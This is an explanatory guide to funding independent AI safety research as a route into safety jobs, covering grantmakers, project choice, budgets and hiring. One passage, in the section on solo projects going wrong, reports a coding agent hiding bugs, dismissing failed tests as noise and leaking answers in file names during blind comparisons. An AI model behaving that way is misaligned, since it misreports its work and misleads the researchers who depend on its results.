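# Using a research grant to move into an AI safety job

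## What the route is and who pays for it

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from AI. It includes alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Some people who want a job in the field begin with independent research, which no employer or university supervises. A grant, or sometimes savings, pays their living costs for a few months to a year, and they use the results of their research to apply to safety teams at AI companies or to nonprofits. For years the usual source of such grants was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a fund within the grantmaking organisation EA Funds. It made small grants from 2017, many to individuals, until its managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it.

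### How a grant can lead to a job

Employers want proof that an applicant can do research well, and the proof they can check is a track record of finished work and references. A software engineer or physics graduate who has only just turned to AI safety has no such record, and building one takes months that a full-time job rarely leaves free. A grant pays for those months, so the grantee can learn the skills they lack, pick a question, work on it, publish the results and cite them in job applications.

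This route can fail at several points. A grant pays for time but doesn't usually come with a supervisor, so a grantee who picks a poor question may finish with little to show. Funders also want proof, though less than employers do. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth described roughly what one LTFF manager, Oliver Habryka, looked for. Applicants usually needed either to show a real grasp of the alignment problem, in their application or in public writing, or to have a reference from someone the managers trusted. Wentworth expected public writing to be the main way in for newcomers, which means they do some of the work unpaid before they get a grant.

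Some grants on this route, called upskilling grants, pay people to learn the skills that alignment research needs, whether or not they also produce research. Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, runs a programme called *Career development and transition funding*. It gives the example of a recent physics PhD who spends six months on a self-guided machine learning curriculum and on projects in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Other grants go to people who already have the skills and want time to produce a first piece of research.

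Still other grants let people continue a project they began in a fellowship, a fixed-term programme that pairs a junior researcher with an experienced mentor. Many of these applicants come from MATS, a large AI safety fellowship formerly called SERI MATS. An LTFF manager reported in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (2024) that usually more than two-thirds of each MATS cohort applied to the fund. These applicants already have a project under way and a mentor who can vouch for them, while someone teaching themselves machine learning at home typically has neither. If a MATS fellow gets a job after a grant, the fellowship may deserve a good part of the credit.

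Fellowships are also the closest alternative to this route, since most pay a stipend (money for living costs) and provide the supervision that a grant lacks. But their application windows are short. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) reported that applications for many of the coming winter's cohorts had already closed by October. A PhD is several years of supervised research at a university. People who apply directly for a job skip the preparation and rely on what they have already done elsewhere.

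### Independence as a career

Wentworth's guide is for people who want independence for its own sake. At 29, he expected to earn about $90,000 that year and chose his own problems. He spent about a day on each grant application and usually heard back within about a month. He called the LTFF the best grantmaker for this kind of work. In December 2021, EA Funds listed a $50,000 grant for his research among the most exciting of one round, although a private funder paid it on the LTFF's recommendation.

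Wentworth used "independent" to mean self-employed and working to one's own research agenda. He excluded people who work under a mentor or on an organisation's agenda, even if they are technically self-employed. He argued that alignment is "preparadigmatic", meaning that researchers do not yet agree on what the central problems are or how to describe them, so the field needs people with no commitment to anyone's existing approach. He told readers to start with two questions from the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in the field, and how are you going to solve them? He guessed that a large majority of applicants who could answer both clearly got funded, though he added that there were other ways in. He also told readers to draw on knowledge that other alignment researchers lack (his own came from fields including systems biology, economics and statistical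 mechanics) and to explain their strategy at length in public.

His advice was for people who already had the technical skills, by which he meant roughly a graduate-level education, with or without the degree. He thought postgraduates and adjunct professors might earn more from alignment grants than from their universities. He did not present the grant as a way of getting hired.

*A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, written by one of the fund's managers, describes a different use for a grant. It lets a trained person do useful research and build a track record while applying for jobs, even if that person would be more productive inside a research organisation. On this view, independent work is temporary, and the grant has succeeded when somebody hires the grantee. Some of Wentworth's advice still applies, such as writing in public and having a reason for the choice of problem. His advice to start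 a new agenda is less suitable here, because a research team has to see how a candidate's work bears on its own.

### The rise and closure of the LTFF

In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263, worth about $9.1 million. Asya Bergal, the outgoing chair, gave these figures in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). The success rate rose from about 16% to 30%, while the average grant stayed at roughly $35,000 to $40,000, so the extra money funded more grants rather than larger ones. Bergal's biggest change as chair was to replace three fixed rounds a year with applications at any time.

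The fund had too little staff for its workload. Its managers generally gave it three to ten hours a week alongside their main work, and EA Funds had one full-time employee. Bergal said the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but the mean across the fund's history was 54 because a few applicants waited a very long time. In late 2022, the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the field, led to more applications and left less money for grants.

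A former manager added in a comment on Bergal's post that managers short of time relied on their personal networks, so applicants they had already heard of were much more likely to get money. This is a problem for a route meant mainly to help people nobody in the field knows yet.

By December 2024 the fund had moved away from beginners. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* describes the shift as one or two years old and likely to continue, with fewer grants to people at the start of their careers and more to successful mid-career people who wanted to switch fields and to people with some training who could already do useful work. The manager gave mostly positive reasons for the change. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs introductory courses, and MATS had taken over much of the training, and companies, universities and governments had become more willing to hire junior people and train them. The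 manager also conceded that life as a grantee could often be quite poor, and expected mentorship and a structured organisation to serve trainees better.

Cost was also a limit. At a typical stipend of about $100,000 a year, $1 million paid for roughly ten person-years, and many grantees could have earned two to five times that stipend as software engineers. Still, the manager doubted that anyone would soon replace everything the fund did, because most earlier attempts had shut down early or narrowed their scope.

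The closure came 20 months later. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. Caleb Parikh, who led it, gave the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), speaking for himself and not for every manager:

- Other grantmakers had set up high-volume programmes for technical safety research and career transitions, which hardly existed in 2017.
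- Parikh did not think that more hours of evaluation were the main thing the field lacked. It needed people who could notice neglected ideas and act on them, and he thought full-time grantmaking a poor way to develop that ability.
- The managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Habryka, for one, had just started a new funding platform, Lightcone Commons.
- Many of the grants that most excited Parikh created legal or reputational risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which houses EA Funds. Grants to individuals were among his examples of the legally complex kind.

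That last reason matters to anyone hoping for a personal grant, because the LTFF's successor is also at CEA. Parikh wrote that such grants are still within the successor's scope and that CEA is working on smoother procedures for them.

About $3.7 million was left. The managers kept control of three-quarters, roughly $2.8 million, for existing LTFF applicants and projects on Lightcone Commons, and the other quarter, roughly $0.9 million, went to seed the new fund. Parikh said this plan let them wind up without much lowering their funding bar, the score an application must reach to get money. Habryka had listed the LTFF's contribution to the first Lightcone Commons round at about $2 million, which would leave less than $1 million of the managers' share for applicants through the old process. People with live applications did not have to reapply. The managers passed their applications to Lightcone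 Commons if they had agreed to sharing, and promised everyone an answer.

### Who funds individuals in December 2026

The successor is the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), which EA Funds opened in August 2026 with a new full-time team. Its scope overlaps heavily with the LTFF's, but it covers biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the fund accepts applications from individuals and organisations at any time and typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000. It supports training for researchers, among other things.

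EA Funds argues that the field has built plenty of fellowships, courses and research programmes to develop people, but has done much less to start the organisations that would employ them. A person asking for six months of study is eligible, but EA Funds considers that kind of support comparatively plentiful already. A self-contained project with a result at the end looks like a better fit, and a project that might grow into an organisation looks better still. At the LTFF's average grant size, the $0.9 million seed would pay for only about 21 grants, so the number of people funded will depend heavily on how much the team can raise.

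EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on what TAIF funds and how quickly it responds to applications, with the first due before the end of 2026. The fund's page has no report yet, so applicants have little to go on besides its stated intentions.

Lightcone Commons is larger and comes from Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, the discussion site where much alignment research first appears. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them. Donors choose which evaluators to follow and how closely, or rank projects themselves, so no single committee decides what gets funded. When two donors want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would give up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 this way and the second donor pays the last $50,000 alone.

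When Habryka launched the platform in *Lightcone Commons* (2026), he expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The largest listed contributions were $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. When asked what the platform would fund, Habryka said the donors would decide, but noted that most of Tallinn's past giving went to work on aligning, controlling or otherwise shaping very powerful AI.

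Individuals can apply to Lightcone Commons. Its *Apply for funding* explains that the staff decide whether a person's work counts as charitable and, if it does, provide fiscal sponsorship, which means a registered charity takes legal responsibility for the money. Applicants in Russia and India probably won't be able to get funding, because sending grants there is nearly impossible. By November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and was taking new applications. It plans a round every three months, and Habryka hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027. Some donors also give chosen grantors a budget they can spend immediately, so a few applicants may hear much sooner. Individuals compete with organisations for the same money, and no part of the round is set aside for people changing careers.

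Coefficient Giving is the closest match for someone who mainly needs to learn. Its career programme supports people at any career stage and in any country, and explicitly covers independent study and career exploration. In July 2026 it was accepting applications until further notice and aimed to review them within six weeks. For a time starting in May, it had evaluated applications jointly with BlueDot Impact but kept the final decision. The programme judges an application by the career it could lead to, so a good research idea is not enough without a plausible account of what comes after the grant.

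Manifund, an online funding platform, gives budgets to "regrantors", people who choose grants on their own judgement. By mid-2026, Manifund's *Where regrantors give* had counted 331 grants from 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million. The average was about $15,000, enough to live frugally for a few months or to top up another grant. Applications are public, but the LTFF manager pointed out in 2024 that no funder is guaranteed to look at any particular one.

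Smaller funding programs open from time to time, often briefly. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a $1 million round in 2026 for quick grants of $5,000 to $50,000, with Manifund handling the payments. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered grants, office space and computing power in San Francisco and Berlin, with priority for people who would work there in person; its deadline passed on 31 October. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own model-training service, to be used for safety research on models with openly available weights. A researcher would still need another source of money for living expenses.

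## Choosing a project and applying for a grant

Someone who wants a grant to lead to a job has to persuade both grantmakers, who judge the proposal before the work starts, and a hiring team, which judges the result months later. They don't always want the same thing, so it makes sense to choose the project with the hiring team in mind and then look for a funder who likes it.

### What makes a project good evidence

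The Long Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent graphics processors for his first technical safety project. He wanted to know whether a model that learns to follow instructions on easy tasks also follows them on tasks its trainers can't check. He used a method called sandwiching, in which a non-expert who can't judge the model's answers supplies the training data and an expert then tests the model. The project produced a published paper and a benchmark. It found that reward models, which score another model's answers during training, did not learn to judge whether an answer followed the instructions, and instead favoured personas that resembled internet text. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* that the fund liked the project because it was cheap and tractable and addressed an obvious difficulty in alignment.

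Other people already wanted Clymer's question answered, and a newcomer can find a question like that by extending a recent paper. Four MATS fellows used a $167,480 grant to extend *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, which described a way to find a direction in a model's internal activity that represents whether a statement is true. The LTFF manager who evaluated their application asked whether the project would help with alignment if it worked, and how likely this team was to succeed. He thought their ideas were reasonable but not amazing, and none of the four had an established research record. But they had begun to replicate the paper, and Colin Burns, its first author, gave them a strong reference.

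A topic that an employer is already working on has a similar advantage. The LTFF paid several independent researchers to study sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, believed that Anthropic later hired some of them to continue this work. A senior safety researcher who saw a draft of that account objected that Anthropic's own paper, published around the same time, was much more valuable. Even so, the grantees had chosen a problem that a hiring team cared about. But funders often look for neglected work, and the LTFF became stricter about paying for this kind of interpretability as other funders and employers moved into it.

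The project also has to produce something before the money runs out. In the comments on Wentworth's guide to independent research, a reader proposed spending eight weeks on alignment to test whether they were suited to it. Someone replied that eight weeks was short for doing anything and that 12 to 16 might be more realistic. A six-month grant therefore leaves room for one modest question and a write-up, with little time to recover from a bad start. Having a first result before applying helps. When Joseph Bloom asked the LTFF for $50,000 to continue his work, he had already found circuits (small groups of components that do a recognisable job) in a simple game-playing model.

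Quick experiments matter more to someone working alone, because they can show that an idea is wrong when there is no supervisor to point it out. The write-up also deserves its own time. In one case, the LTFF paid $40,000 for two researchers to work with outside writers on turning finished work, already posted on LessWrong, into an academic paper. Posting alone may not attract readers. Wentworth warned that experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising to them, but are much more likely to comment if the author writes to them and asks.

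### Do newcomers choose badly?

Wentworth thought the most common mistake among newcomers was having no "model at all of the main bottlenecks to alignment", so they couldn't explain how their work would help. In the comments, another alignment researcher agreed that this was a mistake for people who want funding to work alone full-time, but said that someone just starting to learn about the field obviously won't have a model yet.

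This researcher started slowly, taking up alignment as a hobby in 2019 and hoping at first only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. Their first original ideas turned out to be bad. They then blogged about different ones for about a year before applying to the LTFF, which rejected them with advice on what was missing. The application circulated among funders, and a different funder made an offer a few months later. They kept an ordinary job throughout.

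The reply is convincing about beginners, but it doesn't make a weak grant proposal any stronger. It suggests that the year of blogging should come before the application. People who want a job also have a shortcut that Wentworth's readers didn't have, because those readers wanted their own agendas. Job seekers can start from the problems that a particular team says it needs solved, and learn why the team thinks they need solving.

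*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, written in 2023, argues more harshly that much independent work posted on LessWrong piles reasoning on top of intuition, so later researchers can't build on it. It also says some independent researchers expect the leading companies to adopt a brilliant idea from outside, which the author thought would not happen. In the discussion that followed, the author agreed that people who join a team with a clear agenda have much less need to work out their own research strategy, which supports borrowing a team's agenda. Some of the letter's other advice has aged badly, especially its warning that newcomers paid too much attention to large language models, which are still what the leading companies build.

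### Conceptual and empirical projects

According to the same letter, research inside AI companies tends to be empirical and iterative, and independent researchers usually can't afford to work that way. One reader objected that software lets people run experiments very quickly, "which makes it harder to be wrong". Clymer's $1,500 is evidence for the objection. An independent researcher can't train a frontier model, but many useful questions need only a small model or a few days of rented computing.

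The bigger difference is how easily a stranger can judge the result. In 2023 the LTFF awarded Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 towards two years of highly mathematical alignment theory. Habryka, who evaluated the grant, had engaged relatively little with the central work and had found nobody who could explain it to him fairly simply, so he relied mainly on references and on her comments in other discussions. *April 2023*, the fund's report on its grants up to that month (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also includes the opposite case, in which another manager backed an interpretability researcher partly because such work is "grounded in a way that makes it easy to verify and replicate".

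Unlike Kosoy, a newcomer with a theoretical project usually has no references or reputation, and a hiring manager may have even less time than Habryka to evaluate the theory. Conceptual work can still lead to a job, particularly at a group that does it, but an experiment that others can rerun is safer for most people on this route.

### How the LTFF scored applications

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is the best-documented example of how a funder decides which individuals to support, although its figures are out of date. One manager took charge of each application, weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the average had to pass the funding bar. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the bar was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. It peaked around September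 2023 and had fallen back to about its early 2023 level by spring 2024.

The scores were less precise than their decimals suggest. Managers mostly tried to judge whether an application would meet the funding threshold, so they scored obvious acceptances and rejections loosely. In Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, two managers gave different accounts of how many people looked at each application. Zhang said two or three, while Habryka said that one manager evaluated the vast majority and the chair then checked the decision. When managers disagreed, the fund tended to fund an application if one was very excited and the others were neutral.

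In August 2023 the fund published fictional applications, blended from real ones, to show donors what each level of funding would buy. These five come closest to the route described here:

| Fictional applicant | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highly recommended theoretical computer science PhD, looking for new ways that AI models fail | $55,000 for a year | Funded even if the LTFF had only $100,000 for six months |
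| Physics PhD student moving into AI safety | $7,500 for four months | Above 2.9 |
| Recent machine learning master's graduate, working with a senior researcher on safety tests | $75,000 for nine months | Above 2.5 |
| Computer science PhD whose earlier training grant produced no substantial results, now moving to theory | $85,000 for a year | Between 2.0 and 2.5 |
| Junior software engineer continuing alignment research at a notable institution | $40,000 for six months | Below 2.0 |

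The physics student asked for under $1,900 a month and the master's graduate for over $8,300. Managers weighed cost as well as merit, so the student's low request probably helped. The fourth applicant's case shows the danger of finishing a first grant with no work to show for it. The fifth applicant would have fallen below every funding threshold the fund had used up to then.

Zhang also described a common type of application close to the funding threshold. A student or recent graduate of a leading university asks for 6 to 12 months' pay to work on a project. Their fairly prominent mentor is excited about it, but the fund's managers and some of its advisers are not. The applicant shows some interest and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang guessed that the median application of this kind would score just over 2.0 and a little under 2.5. The same person with the same proposal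 would therefore have been funded in October 2022 and rejected that December, which is a good reason not to read too much into one rejection.

A second set of examples, from November 2023, covered applications the fund had narrowly turned down. One came from a software engineer with seven years' experience at prominent technology companies. He wanted $50,000 for six months, half his old salary, to run interpretability experiments on a Go-playing program, take courses and prepare for interviews at safety organisations. By the following spring, the bar had dropped enough that applications like these would narrowly pass, according to Zhang and colleagues.

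The standard for borderline applications seems to have been high a year later. In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund described fictional applications at or just below its funding bar, without saying which ones passed. One applicant had published in major machine learning venues and wanted $60,000 to study deception in language models for six months. Another had published research and a full-time job in industry, and wanted $6,000 to work at weekends on replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. Such short descriptions can't prove that competition had become tougher, but they are consistent with the fund's move away from beginners.

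### What counted in an applicant's favour

The fund required evidence that applicants had the skills for the work they proposed, whether from experience, credentials or a remarkable application. Beyond that, managers mentioned a few things repeatedly:

- **Signs that the person can work alone.** Asked about junior people in AI governance, Zhang named past experience of fairly independent research and access to good mentors, who make it less likely that a grantee will become directionless or depressed.
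- **Knowledge of earlier work.** Applicants did not have to be original. They could argue that a question deserved more hours than it had received, but they had to say so, and not knowing the existing research worried managers.
- **References from people who had seen them work.** One of Bloom's said he was among the top three participants in ARENA, a training programme for alignment engineers.
- **Promise beyond the project itself.** Some managers doubted the research directions of Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford master's student, but the fund gave him $40,680 because it saw the grant as an investment in his skills and career. It judged him more self-motivated than the median MATS graduate.

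The managers counted signs of dishonesty or reckless unilateral action heavily against applicants. They advised applicants not to reshape their plans to resemble the higher-scoring examples, because they thought a project's success depended a lot on how well it suited the applicant and how enthusiastic the applicant was about it. They rarely explained rejections, but people could reapply with a substantially stronger case.

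### Working out a budget

The LTFF commonly aimed to pay new and unproven grantees about 70% of what they would earn for similar work in industry where they planned to live. The manager compared that figure with the request and considered changing the amount if the two were far apart. Bergal and colleagues note that managers were more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The discount saved money and discouraged people who mainly wanted easy pay with little supervision. The 70% figure was a rule of thumb. One guest manager said that someone who could earn $300,000 probably wouldn't get 70% of it, while someone who could earn $50,000 might get all of it.

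For an engineer who could earn $150,000, seventy per cent is $105,000 a year, or $52,500 for six months. The average LTFF grant in 2022–23 was $34,600, which would have paid this person for about four months. That average includes many small grants for travel, courses and equipment, so larger grants were possible, but $52,500 was still a fairly large request.

The stipend is also worth less than a salary of the same size. Habryka thought self-employed people should get about 20% to 40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes, administration and other things an employer handles. By that estimate, $52,500 equals $37,500 to $43,750 of employee pay, or 50% to 58% of what the engineer would have earned in those six months. Income tax is separate and varies by country, so applicants should work it out before they request an amount.

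The budget should list computing on a separate line. Clymer needed $1,500 for computing, and another LTFF grantee got $11,300 to fine-tune language models for an interpretability challenge. With $5,000 for computing, the engineer's request comes to $57,500.

The LTFF took a median of 29 days and a mean of 54 to answer applicants. In September 2023 its website still promised an answer within eight weeks. When applicants and donors complained, managers blamed a surge in applications, and a nonprofit fundraiser pointed out that traditional funders often take three to six months. One applicant for AI safety funding argued that certainty matters more than speed, because waiting 85 days after being told 90 is easier than waiting 35 days after being told 30.

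If the engineer spends $4,000 a month and needs three months to find a job after the grant ends, they need $12,000 in savings. Resigning on the day they apply adds about $8,000 if the decision takes two months, and the funder may still reject the application. Staying in the old job until a funder commits avoids that cost. Getting a job offer before the grant ends is less of a problem, because LTFF grantees could return unspent money and sometimes did.

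### What the open funders ask for now

The engineer's $57,500 is well within TAIF's usual range. But EA Funds gives no pay norm on the fund's page, so applicants can't assume that the 70% rule still holds. At the launch in August 2026, EA Funds declined to promise a response time, saying that speed was a top priority but that answers would take longer in the first few months. It expects most of its grants to produce little or nothing and a few big successes to justify the rest, so a proposal should explain what would happen if the project went unusually well. A safe, modest replication might do more to impress an employer than to win a TAIF grant.

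The LTFF's record is probably a better guide to Lightcone Commons. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Habryka and Parikh planned to take part in its first round, and some LTFF managers intended to keep making grants there part-time. But the LTFF's scores and funding bar don't carry over, because Lightcone Commons evaluators rank projects instead of scoring them.

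For Coefficient Giving's career programme, the same engineer would need to write less about the research project and more about the jobs they hoped to get afterwards.

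## Working alone and turning the work into a job offer

In a research group, a supervisor or colleague spots mistakes, asks why a stalled project is still going, and can later tell an employer how well someone works. A grantee working alone has to find people to do these things. Solo projects often fail because the grantee finds these people too late or not at all.

### How solo projects go wrong

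Researchers who work alone have trouble noticing their mistakes, because a wrong result looks just like a right one to them. They may learn of a mistake only when a reader can't reproduce the result or asks about an obvious check they never ran.

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, speed up experiments but also introduce mistakes. A fellow in the January to March 2026 MATS cohort reported in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude wrote working code very quickly but also hid bugs and dismissed failed tests as noise. When the fellow asked for a blind comparison of two datasets, Claude often put the answer in the file name. The fellow once supervised four serious experiments at the same time, and all four had critical flaws.

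This fellow's two mentors reviewed the experiments every Thursday, and the fellow sometimes learned at those meetings that a full day's work could never have succeeded. Without such meetings, a solo researcher could lose weeks. A co-author who runs part of the analysis separately is probably the best protection. Without one, the researcher can send early drafts to people who know the subject and get someone to rerun the main result before publication. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and mentors MATS fellows, suggests writing to a paper's first author, who is likely to have more time than a famous senior author. He would ask for a conversation about the paper or a project idea rather than for mentorship, which is a lot to ask of a stranger.

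Solo researchers also miss news that isn't public. *So you want to contribute to AI governance research* describes one who planned a project while talking to various experts, then learned that someone at an established organisation was already working on a nearly identical topic, which none of the experts had known. The MATS fellow avoided two such dead ends through casual conversation at dinner. Posting a one-page plan publicly before starting gives anyone doing the same work a chance to see it, whereas a few private calls may not reach them.

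Projects can also run on too long. In *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, a former software developer describes spending 453 hours over 10 to 12 months on a project that began at a research camp. That is about 11 full-time weeks, or nearly half of a six-month grant. The project led to a workshop paper at a major machine learning conference, but the developer thought the team should have published what it had when the camp ended, because the extra months did not improve the results.

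That project had several people, so having collaborators doesn't guarantee that anyone will decide to stop. It helps to set a stopping date and write down beforehand which results would justify continuing. Nanda tells newcomers to work in one- or two-week sprints and switch projects after each one unless the current project is going very well.

Loss of direction and low mood often come together. *My Trial Period as an Independent Alignment Researcher*, an account of two months on an LTFF grant, describes procrastination, guilt about taking days off, and worry about wasting donors' money. Nobody tells an independent researcher whether they have done enough for the day. After a month of working from home, the grantee moved to a desk in a local shared office, and the change "made a lot of difference". Other people there made the grantee take breaks and gave quick feedback. The grantee also recommended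 having a fallback income for the gap between grants and working on shared projects, because people don't want to look lazy in front of a collaborator.

### Should beginners find a mentor first?

A good mentor would help with all of these problems, and Richard Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, argued that finding one should be a beginner's main priority. He wrote that "alignment is mentorship-constrained", meaning the field has too few experienced people to teach those who want to join. Most of the best researchers and mentors weren't working on alignment, so he told people to look outside the field too, for example in a professor's lab, as long as the mentor would be keen to supervise alignment-relevant work. Ngo accepted that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, and he advised anyone trying it to choose research with fast feedback.

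A self-taught researcher replied in the comments that Ngo's argument had made them somewhat proud of managing without a mentor. They had quit their job, studied for six months and begun independent research. They guessed that employers like people who can direct their own work, though they had no inside knowledge of the big companies. Their substitutes for a mentor included reading critics of their own subfield and holding imaginary meetings between an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider, with GPT-4 sometimes playing the parts.

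But in the reply, the researcher conceded most of Ngo's case. They called working without a mentor very hard, suspected that people are more productive in groups, and said they did not yet have strong evidence that their own work was good. Their advice is useful to someone who has looked for a mentor without finding one, but it is not a reason to skip the search.

Many people will fail to find a well-known mentor because mentors are scarce. *The Leaky AI Safety Pipeline* suggests approaching a less well-known academic in roughly the right area or, failing that, someone in another field who can help with research strategy. Either can catch a badly designed experiment and ask awkward questions about a stalled project, but they are less useful as a reference if the hiring team has never heard of them.

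### Independent research, organisations and PhDs

Many people in alignment believe that most researchers do worse work alone than in an organisation. One forum commenter disagreed, saying that most of the best work seemed to come from independent researchers and very small groups. The commenter accepted that many independents never make progress and that organisations get more reliable output from their hires, but thought a large fraction of that output was harmful, because people who got stuck on hard safety problems drifted into ordinary machine learning engineering.

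This was one person's impression, not based on a count, and the small groups they praised had three or four people each. The common belief could also still be right, because independents could produce much of the best work even if the typical independent does worse than the typical employee. The typical case matters more to someone hoping to be hired after six months.

In another forum exchange, a critic argued that the LTFF's managers were too sceptical of independent researchers. The critic cited an analysis, based on a small sample, in which the fund's independent grantees had done better than the organisations it funded. They also argued that funders should be far more hesitant about PhDs, because a PhD can waste talent and make people miserable for five to ten times as long as a grant. The critic thought applicants understand their own psychology and options better than a busy grantmaker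 does.

One of the two managers who replied knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many independent researchers, but thought independent research was a big trap for certain people. This manager was even more hesitant to recommend a PhD, but did not think the risk grew in proportion to a PhD's length, since many people leave PhDs that don't suit them. The other manager wanted to avoid funding people to work alone when they might do much better in an organisation.

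The analysis can't settle the matter, because the LTFF had picked those independent researchers from a larger pool and nobody knows how they would have done elsewhere. The critic is right that trying research on a grant takes less commitment than a PhD. But a researcher at a safety nonprofit pointed out in a separate discussion that a PhD is safer in another way, because even a mediocre one ends with a title, while a year or two of independent research with little output looks bad on a CV. Nanda, who has no PhD, thinks the choice of supervisor matters more than the choice between university and industry. His period of independent research went very well, but according to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, he thinks he got lucky and doesn't recommend it for everyone.

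### What hiring managers look for

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. They described a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, so an organisation may have money for more staff and still be unable to take them on. (Some larger organisations had the opposite problem, with supervisors available but internal limits on headcount.)

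AI safety organisations look for people who need little supervision and can contribute almost at once. They have little room for hiring mistakes, so they rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust. MATS Research found that these count for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references carry little weight because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

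The skill that interviewees found most essential and hardest to find was research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, scope them well and set priorities without constant guidance. Several of their other points affect what a grantee should aim for:

- Most technical teams wanted "Iterators", who quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. A majority expected "Connectors", who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years.
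- Jobs putting safety methods into a company's products mostly go to engineers already inside the company. Outsiders have a better chance at research roles.
- Three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show whether someone is truly independent or only works well under close supervision. Some organisations wanted longer evaluations, while others suggested four-week work trials to screen more people.
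- Governance employers wanted direct experience of government, which a solo policy paper can't supply. MATS Research held fewer interviews on this side.

The MATS fellowship provides the kind of reference that these interviewees said they valued, so the findings serve MATS's interests. One member of the MATS team did all the interviews and analysis, and MATS Research calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS Research doesn't report how many interviewees ranked references above publications.

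Other evidence supports the main finding on independence, but is more favourable to people without connections. In BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers said they struggled to find people who can own and lead work, and a few impressive projects could count as a track record. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that leaders of safety organisations strongly urged applicants to publish their work and meet people. Nanda also considers good public research the best credential and doesn't care whether its author was at a famous university or working alone. But he also values references from people he trusts, and said weak engineering was one of the most common reasons his team turned down otherwise promising researchers.

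A solo project can show employers that the grantee takes initiative and can finish things, which they want. But it doesn't produce a reference unless somebody else saw how the grantee worked. A senior researcher who read only the final paper can say only that it was good, but one who joined a call every two weeks can describe how the grantee responded to a failed experiment. A co-author can say who had the ideas.

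This matters more as fellowships grow. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and many will have a mentor to name when they apply for jobs. The review also found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so a rejection is weak evidence about whether someone could do the work.

### What a solo project proves in the age of AI agents

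AI agents have made it much easier for one person to do the work of a small team, but this also makes a finished set of experiments weaker evidence of the person's ability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.

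Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts, needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

These tasks came with a fixed question and a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. They did not test the ability to choose a problem. They also found models worse than experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run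 improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. The researchers found no newly invented components in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the human ones.

Models were weaker at judging research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score AI-written proposals, then kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had a clear preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the human choice 60% of the time, while other researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. This disagreement is a good reason for a grantee to show a plan to several people, and not to drop it because one expert was unimpressed.

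Employers already take coding agents into account when hiring. MATS Research's interviewees thought senior engineers got far more from coding agents than juniors did, because juniors often accepted bad code without noticing. They expected demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years. In its 2026 hiring post, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team says it mostly cares how productive candidates will be with strong coding agents. It allows agents in every engineering interview and expects most candidates who refuse to use them to fail.

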